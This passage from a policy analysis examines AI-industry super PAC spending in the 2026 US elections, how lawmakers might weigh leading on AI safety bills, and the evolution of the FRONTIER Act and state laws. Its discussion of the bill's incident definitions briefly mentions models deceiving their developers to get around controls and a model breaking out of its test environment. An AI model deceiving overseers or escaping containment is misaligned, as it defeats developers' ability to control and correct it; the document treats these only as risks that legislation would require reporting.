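The AI funds spent most heavily in primaries, where voters pay less attention. Public First's founders wanted any champion of AI safety laws who came under attack to have someone to pay for her defense. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support them.

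Chamon and Kaplan's model, which left out rival funds, suggests how this could work. In the model, the most a group can threaten to spend is m̄, and a candidate supports the group's unpopular policy up to the point where W(τ) = −m̄. Suppose an ally credibly promises to spend d on her defense. If a dollar of defense cancels a dollar of attack, the condition becomes

W(τ) = −(m̄ − d)

If a member of Congress can expect $5 million in help, an $8 million threat would influence her only as much as a $3 million threat. Allies who promise that help don't have to spend anything if the promise deters the attack. But the member has to believe the promise when she is deciding whether to lead on AI safety, and money spent defending her may not fully offset the same amount spent attacking her. Alex Bores lost despite having at least $13 million in support against $8 million in attacks.

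By October, donors were giving to the safety side. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. A new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener. Some of the safety groups' money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

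The obvious objection is that Public First's largest known donor, Anthropic, sells AI and competes with OpenAI for customers. In late October, Anthropic was preparing what HR NEWS described as the largest stock market debut in history. It can afford auditors and lawyers that a smaller rival can't. If a law required procedures that Anthropic already follows, its competitors would bear most of the cost. Public First also favors export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors to all American developers.

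Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the House bills' thresholds would place duties and penalties on Anthropic too, and that a company that only wanted to make things easier for itself would pay for lighter rules, as others do. They can also point out that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit on the Public First side on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave the network $1 million.

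The reply is only partly convincing. A nonprofit that uses Anthropic's millions for staff and policy work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. A company can also accept duties that hurt its rivals more than itself. But a donor's interest in a provision doesn't make the provision wrong, though it is a reason to examine it closely. An independent audit, for example, catches the same faults regardless of who paid for the advertising.

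Leading the Future's donors deserve the same scrutiny. The bills would regulate Brockman's company, and Andreessen Horowitz's AI investments would benefit from fewer state rules. If Anthropic's stake is a reason to discredit a strict law, then these donors' stake is also a reason to discredit a lenient one. Each side also blames the other for starting the spending. Carson has said that Public First was a response to Leading the Future, while Kovacevich argues that the industry network exists because Anthropic was already promoting state AI laws.

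### Money without names

Anonymous donors are harder to judge. Nathan Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. In May he wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future replied that none of its organizations had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the public filings don't list the nonprofit's donors.

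Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing the Intercept's analysis, reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Public First Action can also keep its donors private. Anthropic announced its gifts, but that doesn't reveal who else gave. A champion who accepts the network's help could reasonably ask it to publish its full donor list first, since she will have to answer for the names if they come out later.

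AI executives have also given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and to projects associated with him, according to an analysis by the watchdog group Public Citizen that Truthout (2026) reported. Counter-spending in congressional races, however large, would not offset any influence these donations have on whether he vetoes a bill.

This strategy will fail if Public First defends only the rules that its main donor, Anthropic, accepts. An early test will be whether it defends a member whose bill Anthropic dislikes. Ro Khanna's proposed ban on models that build better models would restrict research at every frontier developer, including Anthropic. If a fund attacks a member for supporting such a bill and Public First doesn't defend them, other members will conclude that its protection covers only some safety bills. They might conclude this sooner if Anthropic objects to an audit clause,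 the clause is then dropped from a draft, and Public First doesn't complain.

### Refusing the money

At the end of September 2026, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money". He was responding to news that Brockman would not make his planned second donation, which he took as proof that "the pressure is working." He said progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby they had long campaigned against. Casar was targeting Leading the Future, but his appeal would also cover Amodei's money.

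The basic weakness of a pledge to refuse the money is that candidates don't control super PAC advertising. They can turn down checks from executives and corporate PACs, but they can only ask a super PAC to stop running ads.

Leading the Future endorsed Rep. Val Hoyle of Oregon, but her spokesman said she hadn't sought the endorsement and learned of it only when the group announced it, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. She first responded that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people." After the reporters contacted Leading the Future, her office sent softer statements, the last of which credited the group with building "a broader coalition around AI regulation". Her spokesman added that there were "no finances to necessarily reject", although the group's Democratic affiliate had disclosed $292,419 in advertising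 for her. He also said she had filled out a questionnaire from Build American AI, which a candidate who wants nothing from the network could decline to do.

Refusing outside money can work if both candidates in a race agree to it. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group ran an ad for one of them, that candidate's campaign would donate half the ad's cost to a charity the other chose. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air because their ads would cost the candidate they supported money. But a candidate who expects more outside money than their opponent has little reason to sign such a pact.

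How much a candidate loses by refusing AI money alone depends on the race. The four largest AI super PACs spent $28 million backing 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million backing 30 Republicans, according to a New York Times analysis that Truthout cites. That is about $1.3 million per Democrat, though the spending for Bores probably accounts for much of it. An incumbent without a serious primary opponent could easily do without that help. Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary with over $1.6 million from Public First's side, might have lost her seat without it. A rule against all AI money would therefore hurt the safety side's most vulnerable allies most, while the industry's preferred candidates kept accepting help.

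### Whether the attacks worked

Public criticism made the money a liability for some donors. OpenAI's employees pressed the company about its links to Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, before Bores lost his primary, according to Transformer. On June 1 the company stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported on the internal messages. Staff warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, according to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). Brockman eventually wrote that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time."

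The pressure that moved Brockman came from research staff he couldn't easily replace. Criticism from politicians and the press may have prompted them to act, but a venture capitalist with no research staff to lose wouldn't face the same pressure. Andreessen and Horowitz haven't withdrawn. Brockman also qualified his decision with "at this time", so he could give again before 2028.

Ron Conway seems to have left for different reasons. His spokesman, Jay Carney, said Conway regretted ever giving to Leading the Future, and Conway has since started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Hashim and Irwin think the group courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves. If so, Conway left partly because he is a Democrat, and general attacks on AI money may not have been decisive.

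It is less clear that the money hurt candidates. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout", and Sledge sees the networks' small role in close November races as a retreat. But a fund that wants to influence results has good reasons to prefer primaries anyway. Leading the Future also planned from the start to run ads that don't mention AI, so leaving it out isn't a sign of embarrassment. A campaign could test the question by telling a random half of survey respondents who paid for a candidate's ads, then comparing the two halves' support for her.

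If refusal spreads, some of the money will probably become harder to trace. Sledge reports that AIPAC began hiding its spending once its name became a problem. The AI networks already have the means to do the same. Building the Future reported no donations up to September 30, then spent $400,000 on Darline Graham's race within about two weeks, so voters could not look up its donors before the ads ran. New committees with bland names that form just after a disclosure deadline would be the first sign that donors are responding to pledges by hiding their money instead of withholding it.

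The money could also move to Republicans. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. Democrats might welcome that, but champions need at least four Republican senators for cloture, and a fund that had given up on Democrats could spend all its money on Republican primaries. In 2026 the group still spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill. If it starts looking for primary challengers to Republicans like him, the campaign to shame Democrats out of taking its money will have made the Senate vote harder to win.

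## Deciding whether to lead

A lawmaker who thinks AI risk is serious has to decide whether to lead on a bill or just vote for one. Leading takes time she could spend on other subjects, and it may bring an attack like the one on Alex Bores. She can only guess how likely an attack is, how much it would hurt her and how much she would help the bill. But putting these guesses into a simple formula shows which matter most.

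### The sum

She should lead if

b × L > [q × d × (1 − s) − g] × S

The terms are:

- q is the chance that a fund attacks her because she leads.
- d is how far her chance of winning falls if it does, before anyone helps her.
- s is the share of that fall that allied money offsets.
- g is the rise in her chance of winning from voters who approve of her leading. It is negative if more voters hold it against her.
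- b is the rise in the bill's chance of becoming law because she leads it and doesn't just vote for it.
- L is how much she values the law, and S is how much she values another term in office.

The part in square brackets is the net risk to her seat. If leading lowers her chance of winning by two percentage points and raises the bill's chance of passing by one, she should lead only if the law is worth more than two terms in office to her. If the net risk is zero or negative, she should lead as long as she thinks the bill is good and would benefit from her help.

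A member who expects a catastrophe without the law may value it as much as dozens of terms in office, and she should then lead even if she adds very little to its chances of passing. But S includes everything else she could do in office, from health care to later votes on AI, as well as her salary and status.

### Four members

All the numbers in this table are invented. For the Republican, q and d describe the president backing a challenger in her primary, and the table leaves out the funds.

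| Member | q | d | s | g | b | Net risk to seat | Terms the law must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior member, safe seat | 20% | 3 points | 50% | 0 | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 |
| Newcomer, open primary | 50% | 15 points | 50% | 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.75 points | 3.5 |
| Member in a swing district | 10% | 8 points | 25% | 1 point | 1 point | −0.4 points | none |
| Republican who fears the president | 30% | 40 points | 0% | 1 point | 5 points | 11 points | 2.2 |

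Money hardly affects the senior member's decision. Even if an attack were certain, her risk would be only 1.5 points, and she should lead if the law were worth more than half a term to her. Her decision depends mainly on b. If a better-placed colleague already leads a similar bill, she may add almost nothing by starting her own. The main drawback for her is probably the time that leading takes, which the formula leaves out.

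The newcomer in the table starts with perhaps a 40 percent chance of winning, so she has a lot to lose. She also adds little to the bill's chances, because she has to win first and would then be a first-term member. With these numbers she shouldn't lead unless the law is worth more than three and a half terms to her. But leading would help her win if voters' approval were worth four points instead of two, or if her allies could offset 80 percent of the damage instead of half.

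An unknown candidate has less to lose, because someone with a 10 percent chance of winning can lose at most 10 points of that chance, and an attack may make her famous. When Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Just before the primary, WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the ads, mailers and texts from both sides seemed mainly to have raised his profile. A well-known front-runner would gain much less from the attention.

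The member in a swing district is less likely to be attacked, because the AI networks mostly avoided close general elections, as Sledge found. Ads move few votes in such races, but a few votes can decide them, which is why d is 8 points in the table. Her decision depends on g. If voters don't care that she leads, her risk is 0.6 points, and she should still lead if she values the law as much as a term in office. If leading adds a point to her risk, perhaps because voters think she should be working on prices, the law has to be worth 1.6 terms.

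The Republican's decision depends mostly on the president. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana came third in his 2026 primary after Trump targeted him, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Their quarrel wasn't about AI, but Cassidy's defeat shows how much a president's opposition can hurt a sitting senator. Allied money can't easily replace Trump's endorsement. Industry money may add to the danger, because Leading the Future often supports the candidates Trump endorses, as it did in the Senate primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. A Republican who angered Trump over AI could face a challenger backed by both Trump and the fund.

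Her help is also worth more, because a bill can't pass the Senate without some Republican votes. If she values the law and her seat equally, she should lead when the chance that the president will back a challenger is below 15 percent. She may therefore learn more from a private conversation with the White House than from any estimate of the funds' plans.

Some Republicans have led on AI without losing the president's support. Trump has endorsed Jay Obernolte several times, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. But Obernolte's bill would also limit state AI laws, which the administration wanted to do in 2025. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, took a bigger risk. Axios reported that the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and that he campaigned against the AI super PACs' money and won his June race for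 the state Senate. His win is encouraging for other Republicans, but a state race in Utah is weak evidence about how a congressional primary would go.

Not leading can be risky too. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules, spent over $1 million against Rep. Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate had endorsed him but spent nothing on his race, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The spending against Gomez may not have caused his defeat. But if a member thinks staying close to the industry would draw an attack from the other side, she should subtract that risk from the risk of leading.

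### How members misjudge their voters

The newcomer and the swing-district member both need a good estimate of g, but politicians are often badly wrong about what their voters think. In the best-known study of this, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron asked 2014 candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, what share of people in their districts agreed with various policies. They then compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans.

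In the average district, 84 percent of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but the candidates estimated 48 percent. They underestimated support for a ban on assault rifles by 18 points and for same-sex marriage by 7. They overestimated support for letting police question anyone they suspected of being in the country illegally by 12 points. Candidates from both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, Republicans by more. Candidates made these errors even in very competitive districts, where they have the most reason to know their voters.

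Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judge public opinion partly by who contacts them. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. The candidates knew which districts were more liberal, but their estimates were too conservative almost everywhere.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides in August 2016. Of these, 91 percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides whose bosses faced close races were generally no more accurate. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups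 made larger errors, though this is only a correlation. Just 9.6 percent of the aides invited took part, so those who answered may differ from the rest.

The survey also tested whether donors change aides' minds, without asking anyone to admit it. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or a colleague from the other party, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their boss. The first half counted 2.84 on average and the second 3.30. The difference suggests that about 45 percent of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a donor, but with so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly all.

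None of these studies covered AI. If members make the same kind of error about AI, they will underestimate how many voters want rules and set g too low. Suppose the swing-district member thinks leading would lose her a point when it would gain her one. She won't lead unless the law is worth 1.6 terms to her, even though leading would help her keep her seat.

A lawmaker who already worries about AI could easily make the opposite mistake. In the 2016 survey, aides who wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act overestimated their constituents' support for repeal, and those who opposed repeal underestimated it. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, a researcher on a later study described a large "false consensus effect", in which elites assume the public agrees with them. That study found less sign of a general conservative bias. A member who fears a catastrophe may assume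 her voters fear it too, when most of their calls to her office are about a data center. Even if she is right that they want rules, few of them may change their vote over the issue.

Warning members about this may not be enough. In *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, researchers encouraged officials not to assume that voters shared their views. The officials became less likely to assume this, but they got no better at identifying the majority's position. A poll of the district would help more, and it would cost far less than a single AI fund's campaign in a contested primary. Pollsters should describe the bill, present an attack on her that doesn't mention AI, and then ask how people would vote. Asking only whether people like AI rules won't provide an estimate of g.

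### How many races a fund can fight

When Leading the Future named Bores as a target, it threatened to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" across the country, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It had announced commitments of $140 million, enough for 17 such races at about $8 million each.

The real number is lower, because only about half of the AI networks' spending went directly into campaigns for or against candidates. At that rate, $140 million would pay for about eight attacks on the scale of the one on Bores. The fund finished the campaign with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), which would pay for two such attacks.

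But a member can't rely on these limits for long. Manhattan is an expensive place to advertise, and a campaign the size of Public First's $1.6 million effort for Valerie Foushee would cost a fifth as much as the one there. The fund has enough left for 12 campaigns of that size. Its donors can also refill it, and Leading the Future intends to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

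Still, every fund has a limit, so members are safer if many of them lead at once. If a fund can afford two attacks and chooses its targets at random from the leaders, a lone leader is certain to be attacked, but each of 30 leaders faces a 7 percent chance. If the fund had all $140 million to spend on attacks, it could afford 17, and each of the 30 would face a 57 percent chance.

Yet each of the 30 would rather let the others go first. Suppose an attack would cut a member's chance of winning by four points, after help from allies, and the fund can afford two attacks. With 30 leaders, the average risk to each is only 0.27 points. Suppose that together they would raise the bill's chance of passing by 15 points. If they value the law and their seats equally, each is better off if all 30 lead.

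But each member can do slightly better by staying out, because everyone benefits from the law and only those who lead risk an attack. If 29 others are already leading, the thirtieth might add only 0.2 points to the bill's chances, less than the 0.27 points she risks. If nobody is leading, the first to step forward might add one point and risk four.

Members could solve this by agreeing to announce together, and only if all 30 sign. A member who refuses then gives up all 15 points to avoid a risk of 0.27. The plan's weakness is that she knows the other 29 would probably go ahead without her. Credit for the bill, a better committee post or voters' approval would make joining more attractive. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has almost enough members to form such a group.

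The fund would also choose its targets deliberately, probably looking for members it could beat. Adding a committee chair in a safe seat to the group would do little to protect a newcomer in an open primary, because the fund would still attack the newcomer. To reduce a vulnerable member's risk, the group needs other members who are about equally vulnerable.

The fight over the 2025 ban on state AI laws shows what going first can achieve. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Josh Hawley was among the first Republican senators to call for removing the ban, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed it. A compromise then collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and others complained to Marsha Blackburn's office. By the time 99 senators voted to remove the ban, joining them carried almost no risk. The early opponents took more risk, but they had prominent allies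 on the right, including Republican governors. A safety bill will need similar support to win more Republicans.

### Choices short of leading

A member who decides not to lead can still cosponsor. Micah Lasher cosponsored the same New York law as Bores but "didn't attract the same industry targeting", WYSU reported. This is only one case, and the fund may have spared Lasher because attacking him could have helped Bores, its main target. But if cosponsoring cut the newcomer's chance of an attack from 50 to 5 percent, her risk would fall to about 0.4 points, before counting any voters who approved. She would help the bill less than if she led it, but a longer list of cosponsors would make it easier for others to join.

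Working quietly in committee suits a member who knows the subject and wants to avoid publicity. She could fix a definition or stop colleagues from raising a threshold so high that the law covers nobody. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers "into not sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation. A member who works out of sight gives the fund less to react to. But she gets little public credit, and she isn't completely safe, because industry lobbyists will still notice her amendments. She also can't recruit many colleagues without revealing what she is doing.

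She could lead a narrower bill instead. This may lower the chance of an attack and raise the bill's chance of passing, but the law would be worth less to her. If a narrower law is worth half as much, but her leadership raises its chance of passing by four percentage points instead of the one it would add to the broader bill's, she achieves twice as much by leading it. Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his June primary, which suggests that the right kind of bill can attract the industry's help. But he hadn't yet introduced the FRONTIER Act, so the fund wasn't necessarily endorsing its audits and emergency powers.

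Waiting for a safer moment makes sense if a member expects to have more influence later, perhaps as a committee chair or under a different president. It makes less sense if she is waiting for the money to go away, because the fund is short of cash now but has almost two years to raise more before the 2028 elections. A House member always has another primary coming up, while a senator who has just won has six years until the next election, so she may be the best person to go first. A serious accident could also happen while everyone is waiting.

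Observers disagree about how much members still have to fear from industry spending. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that politicians don't seem "particularly afraid of" Leading the Future after the Bores race. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center said the spending "is absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Each claim supports the speaker's goals, since Calvin wants members to feel safe enough to lead and Ghosh's group wants limits on political money.

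### If she loses the seat

Some of her allies may tell her not to lead because if she loses her seat, she can't vote for later safety bills. Even a modest risk of losing could matter, since in ten years she might have more seniority and a better chance of passing something. Her defeat could also scare her colleagues. Bores said his opponents had tried to "make an example" of his race, and the defeat of a sitting member would scare them more.

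But the cause loses her vote only if her successor would vote differently. Suppose the newcomer cares only about AI safety, and whoever beats her has an 80 percent chance of voting the same way. Her seat is then worth a fifth as much to the cause, so the law needs to be worth 0.7 terms instead of 3.5. Bores's loss to Lasher may be a case where the winner would vote the same way.

Her successor may not lead, though, and a member who champions the cause well is much harder to replace than one who only votes for it. But she is a champion only if she leads. If she stays quiet now to protect her seat, the same argument will apply before every later election. To justify waiting, she should be able to name what would change, such as a chairmanship she is likely to get or an upcoming primary she expects to survive.

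The Republican has the strongest case for protecting her seat. If the president helps a challenger beat her, her replacement will probably oppose the bill, so its supporters will lose her vote as well as her leadership. So few Republicans support the bills that each one is hard to replace. She may do more good by negotiating quietly until three or four other Republicans are ready to join her in supporting the bill publicly.

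## Settling the terms of the bill

A champion has to write a bill that enough colleagues will vote for. In most of the bargaining, AI companies seek a single national rule in place of state laws, and the champions seek binding duties on developers in return. The companies need Congress because an executive order can't repeal a state law. The champions also need votes from at least four Republican senators, and a national standard is the concession most likely to attract them.

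### A ceiling, a floor or no clause at all

The best argument for a federal ceiling is that if every state sets its own rules for training and testing, legislators in the strictest state in effect decide for the other 49. A developer trains a frontier model once and then offers it everywhere. It can't easily build one version for California and another for Texas, so it has to satisfy the strictest rules. Under a ceiling, Congress would make that decision for the whole country, and auditors would check one set of requirements.

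Obernolte holds this view, and so does the White House, which asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported Obernolte's June draft, according to Hendrix. In a release from Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters of California, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork.

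The industry's figures for the cost of that patchwork are weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the savings from a ceiling on frontier safety rules alone.

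Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a more concrete example at a panel on December 1. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws conflict less. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours.

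Supporters of a federal floor answer that AI changes faster than Congress updates its laws. A floor would let states close gaps that Congress missed. Lieu would reject a ceiling, though he accepted in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

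If Congress did match them, a floor and a ceiling would at first require the same things of developers and would differ only in whether states could add requirements later. The industry would therefore be bargaining mainly for protection from future state laws, and a champion can reasonably ask for more in return than the duties companies already have.

A floor also needs a way to decide which state laws are stricter. Suppose federal law requires a yearly audit by a licensed outsider, and a state requires one every six months but lets the company's own staff do it. Either law could count as stricter. The bill should specify whether courts compare whole laws or single provisions, and who decides first, because otherwise companies and states will spend years in court.

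Other critics want no preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return", the Washington Examiner reported. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's freeze on state laws, warning that the industry would use it in court against state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Courts might read even a narrow preemption clause broadly, and a bill without one avoids that risk.

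But leaving the clause out wouldn't protect every state law. Under ordinary constitutional rules, a federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill would protect stricter state laws better if it included a floor clause stating that they survive.

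### From the June draft to the November revision

Under the Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models. Both the requirements for companies and the limit on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

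Trahan defended the trade in her interview with Hendrix. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said. She added that preemption without a meaningful standard would just be a moratorium. States would keep full authority over how businesses use AI, for example in hiring or housing. She wanted the expiry date to force Congress to revisit the law, which it never had to do with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

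An expiry date gives the industry a reason to negotiate again, because it would lose its national standard if Congress did nothing. But a later Congress could renew the freeze on state laws and let the duties lapse. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, gave the December panel a simpler objection: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

The sponsors were also vague about which state laws the bill would preempt. A document from Trahan's office said it would preempt California's rule on disclosing training data but would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft made no such distinction. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal standards, but state legislatures couldn't have strengthened them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure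 AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act fixed several of the draft's faults. Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, had complained that a well-funded company with no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations to the government. The new bill covers any developer whose model takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Parshall (2026) also welcomes a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days.

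The bill's definition of an incident could matter as much as the deadline. The definition in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) includes theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Parshall thinks a developer would have to report any model that broke out of its test environment. If so, the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu's kill switch bill might miss. But Parshall wants the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that companies can't dispute that reading.

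The audits changed too. Large developers would be audited every year on whether they had complied with the law and their own safety plans. The largest, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plans and precautions were good enough. This second check is more demanding, because a company can pass a compliance audit by keeping modest promises. If the verifiers found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

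Safety groups mostly welcomed the new version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be hard. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that leaves out hostile reactions. Some of those quoted also have a stake in the audits. Fathom, for example, developed and promotes the model of licensed verifiers that the bill adopts (Fathom 2026).

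The bill also lost the draft's safeguards for employees who report wrongdoing, which Parshall considered the best-designed part of the draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes this omission and objects to the remaining preemption, which no longer has an expiry date. The draft had set aside $300 million for the office that would oversee developers, but the new bill provides no money.

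Fathom worried instead that the government could intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent, and wanted officials to be able to push companies to fix known gaps earlier. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revision seem to meet that request. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Its biggest change is that stricter state laws would remain in force.

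Safety groups had pressed Trahan on preemption since June, when ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The election probably mattered more, because House Democrats will soon be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte could still come back to the bill. Trahan has published only a summary, and he may be waiting for the full text.

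| Change | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| **June to July** | | |
| $500 million revenue threshold replaced by a computing threshold and two higher tiers | Covers developers with little or no revenue | Only about five companies face the strictest checks |
| Six-monthly audits become yearly, with ongoing verification for the largest developers | Outsiders judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate | Less frequent compliance audits |
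| Preemption narrowed from all development rules to risk transparency, audits and incident reports | States keep more of their powers | The three-year limit on preemption |
| Emergency orders added | Government can suspend a model, even one used only inside the company | Other federal officials, including the president, can't restrict a model on the same grounds |
| Whistleblower protections and oversight funding dropped | A shorter, more focused bill | Job protection for employees who report problems, and $300 million |
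| **July to November** | | |
| Ceiling becomes a floor | Stricter state laws survive, which Lieu and many safety groups want | The single standard industry wants; Obernolte has not signed on |
| Corrective orders and rules on AI that builds AI added | Government can act earlier, and auditors examine a major source of risk | More duties for Republicans and companies to oppose |

### What passing cost in the states

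California's SB 1047 shows how much a sponsor may have to give up. Scott Wiener's 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the means to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. They also couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the final votes, Wiener dropped criminal penalties for false statements and a proposed state agency for frontier models, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

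Anthropic had asked for several of those concessions, and once they were made, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the bar on dangerous releases. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. The concessions may not fully explain why Newsom signed, because an expert group he had convened had since recommended more transparency from developers.

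New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest requirement after the legislature had passed it. The version that Alex Bores and his colleagues approved in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office.

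OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the softened New York law, but Leading the Future attacked Bores anyway. Even when a developer approves of a bill, its executives and investors may still go after the bill's sponsor.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Congress could still ask for more than the states did. The FRONTIER Act includes yearly audits and a power to stop models, both of which California gave up. California's weaker law didn't prevent stronger proposals later, and it may have helped them by showing that developers could tolerate having to publish plans and report incidents.

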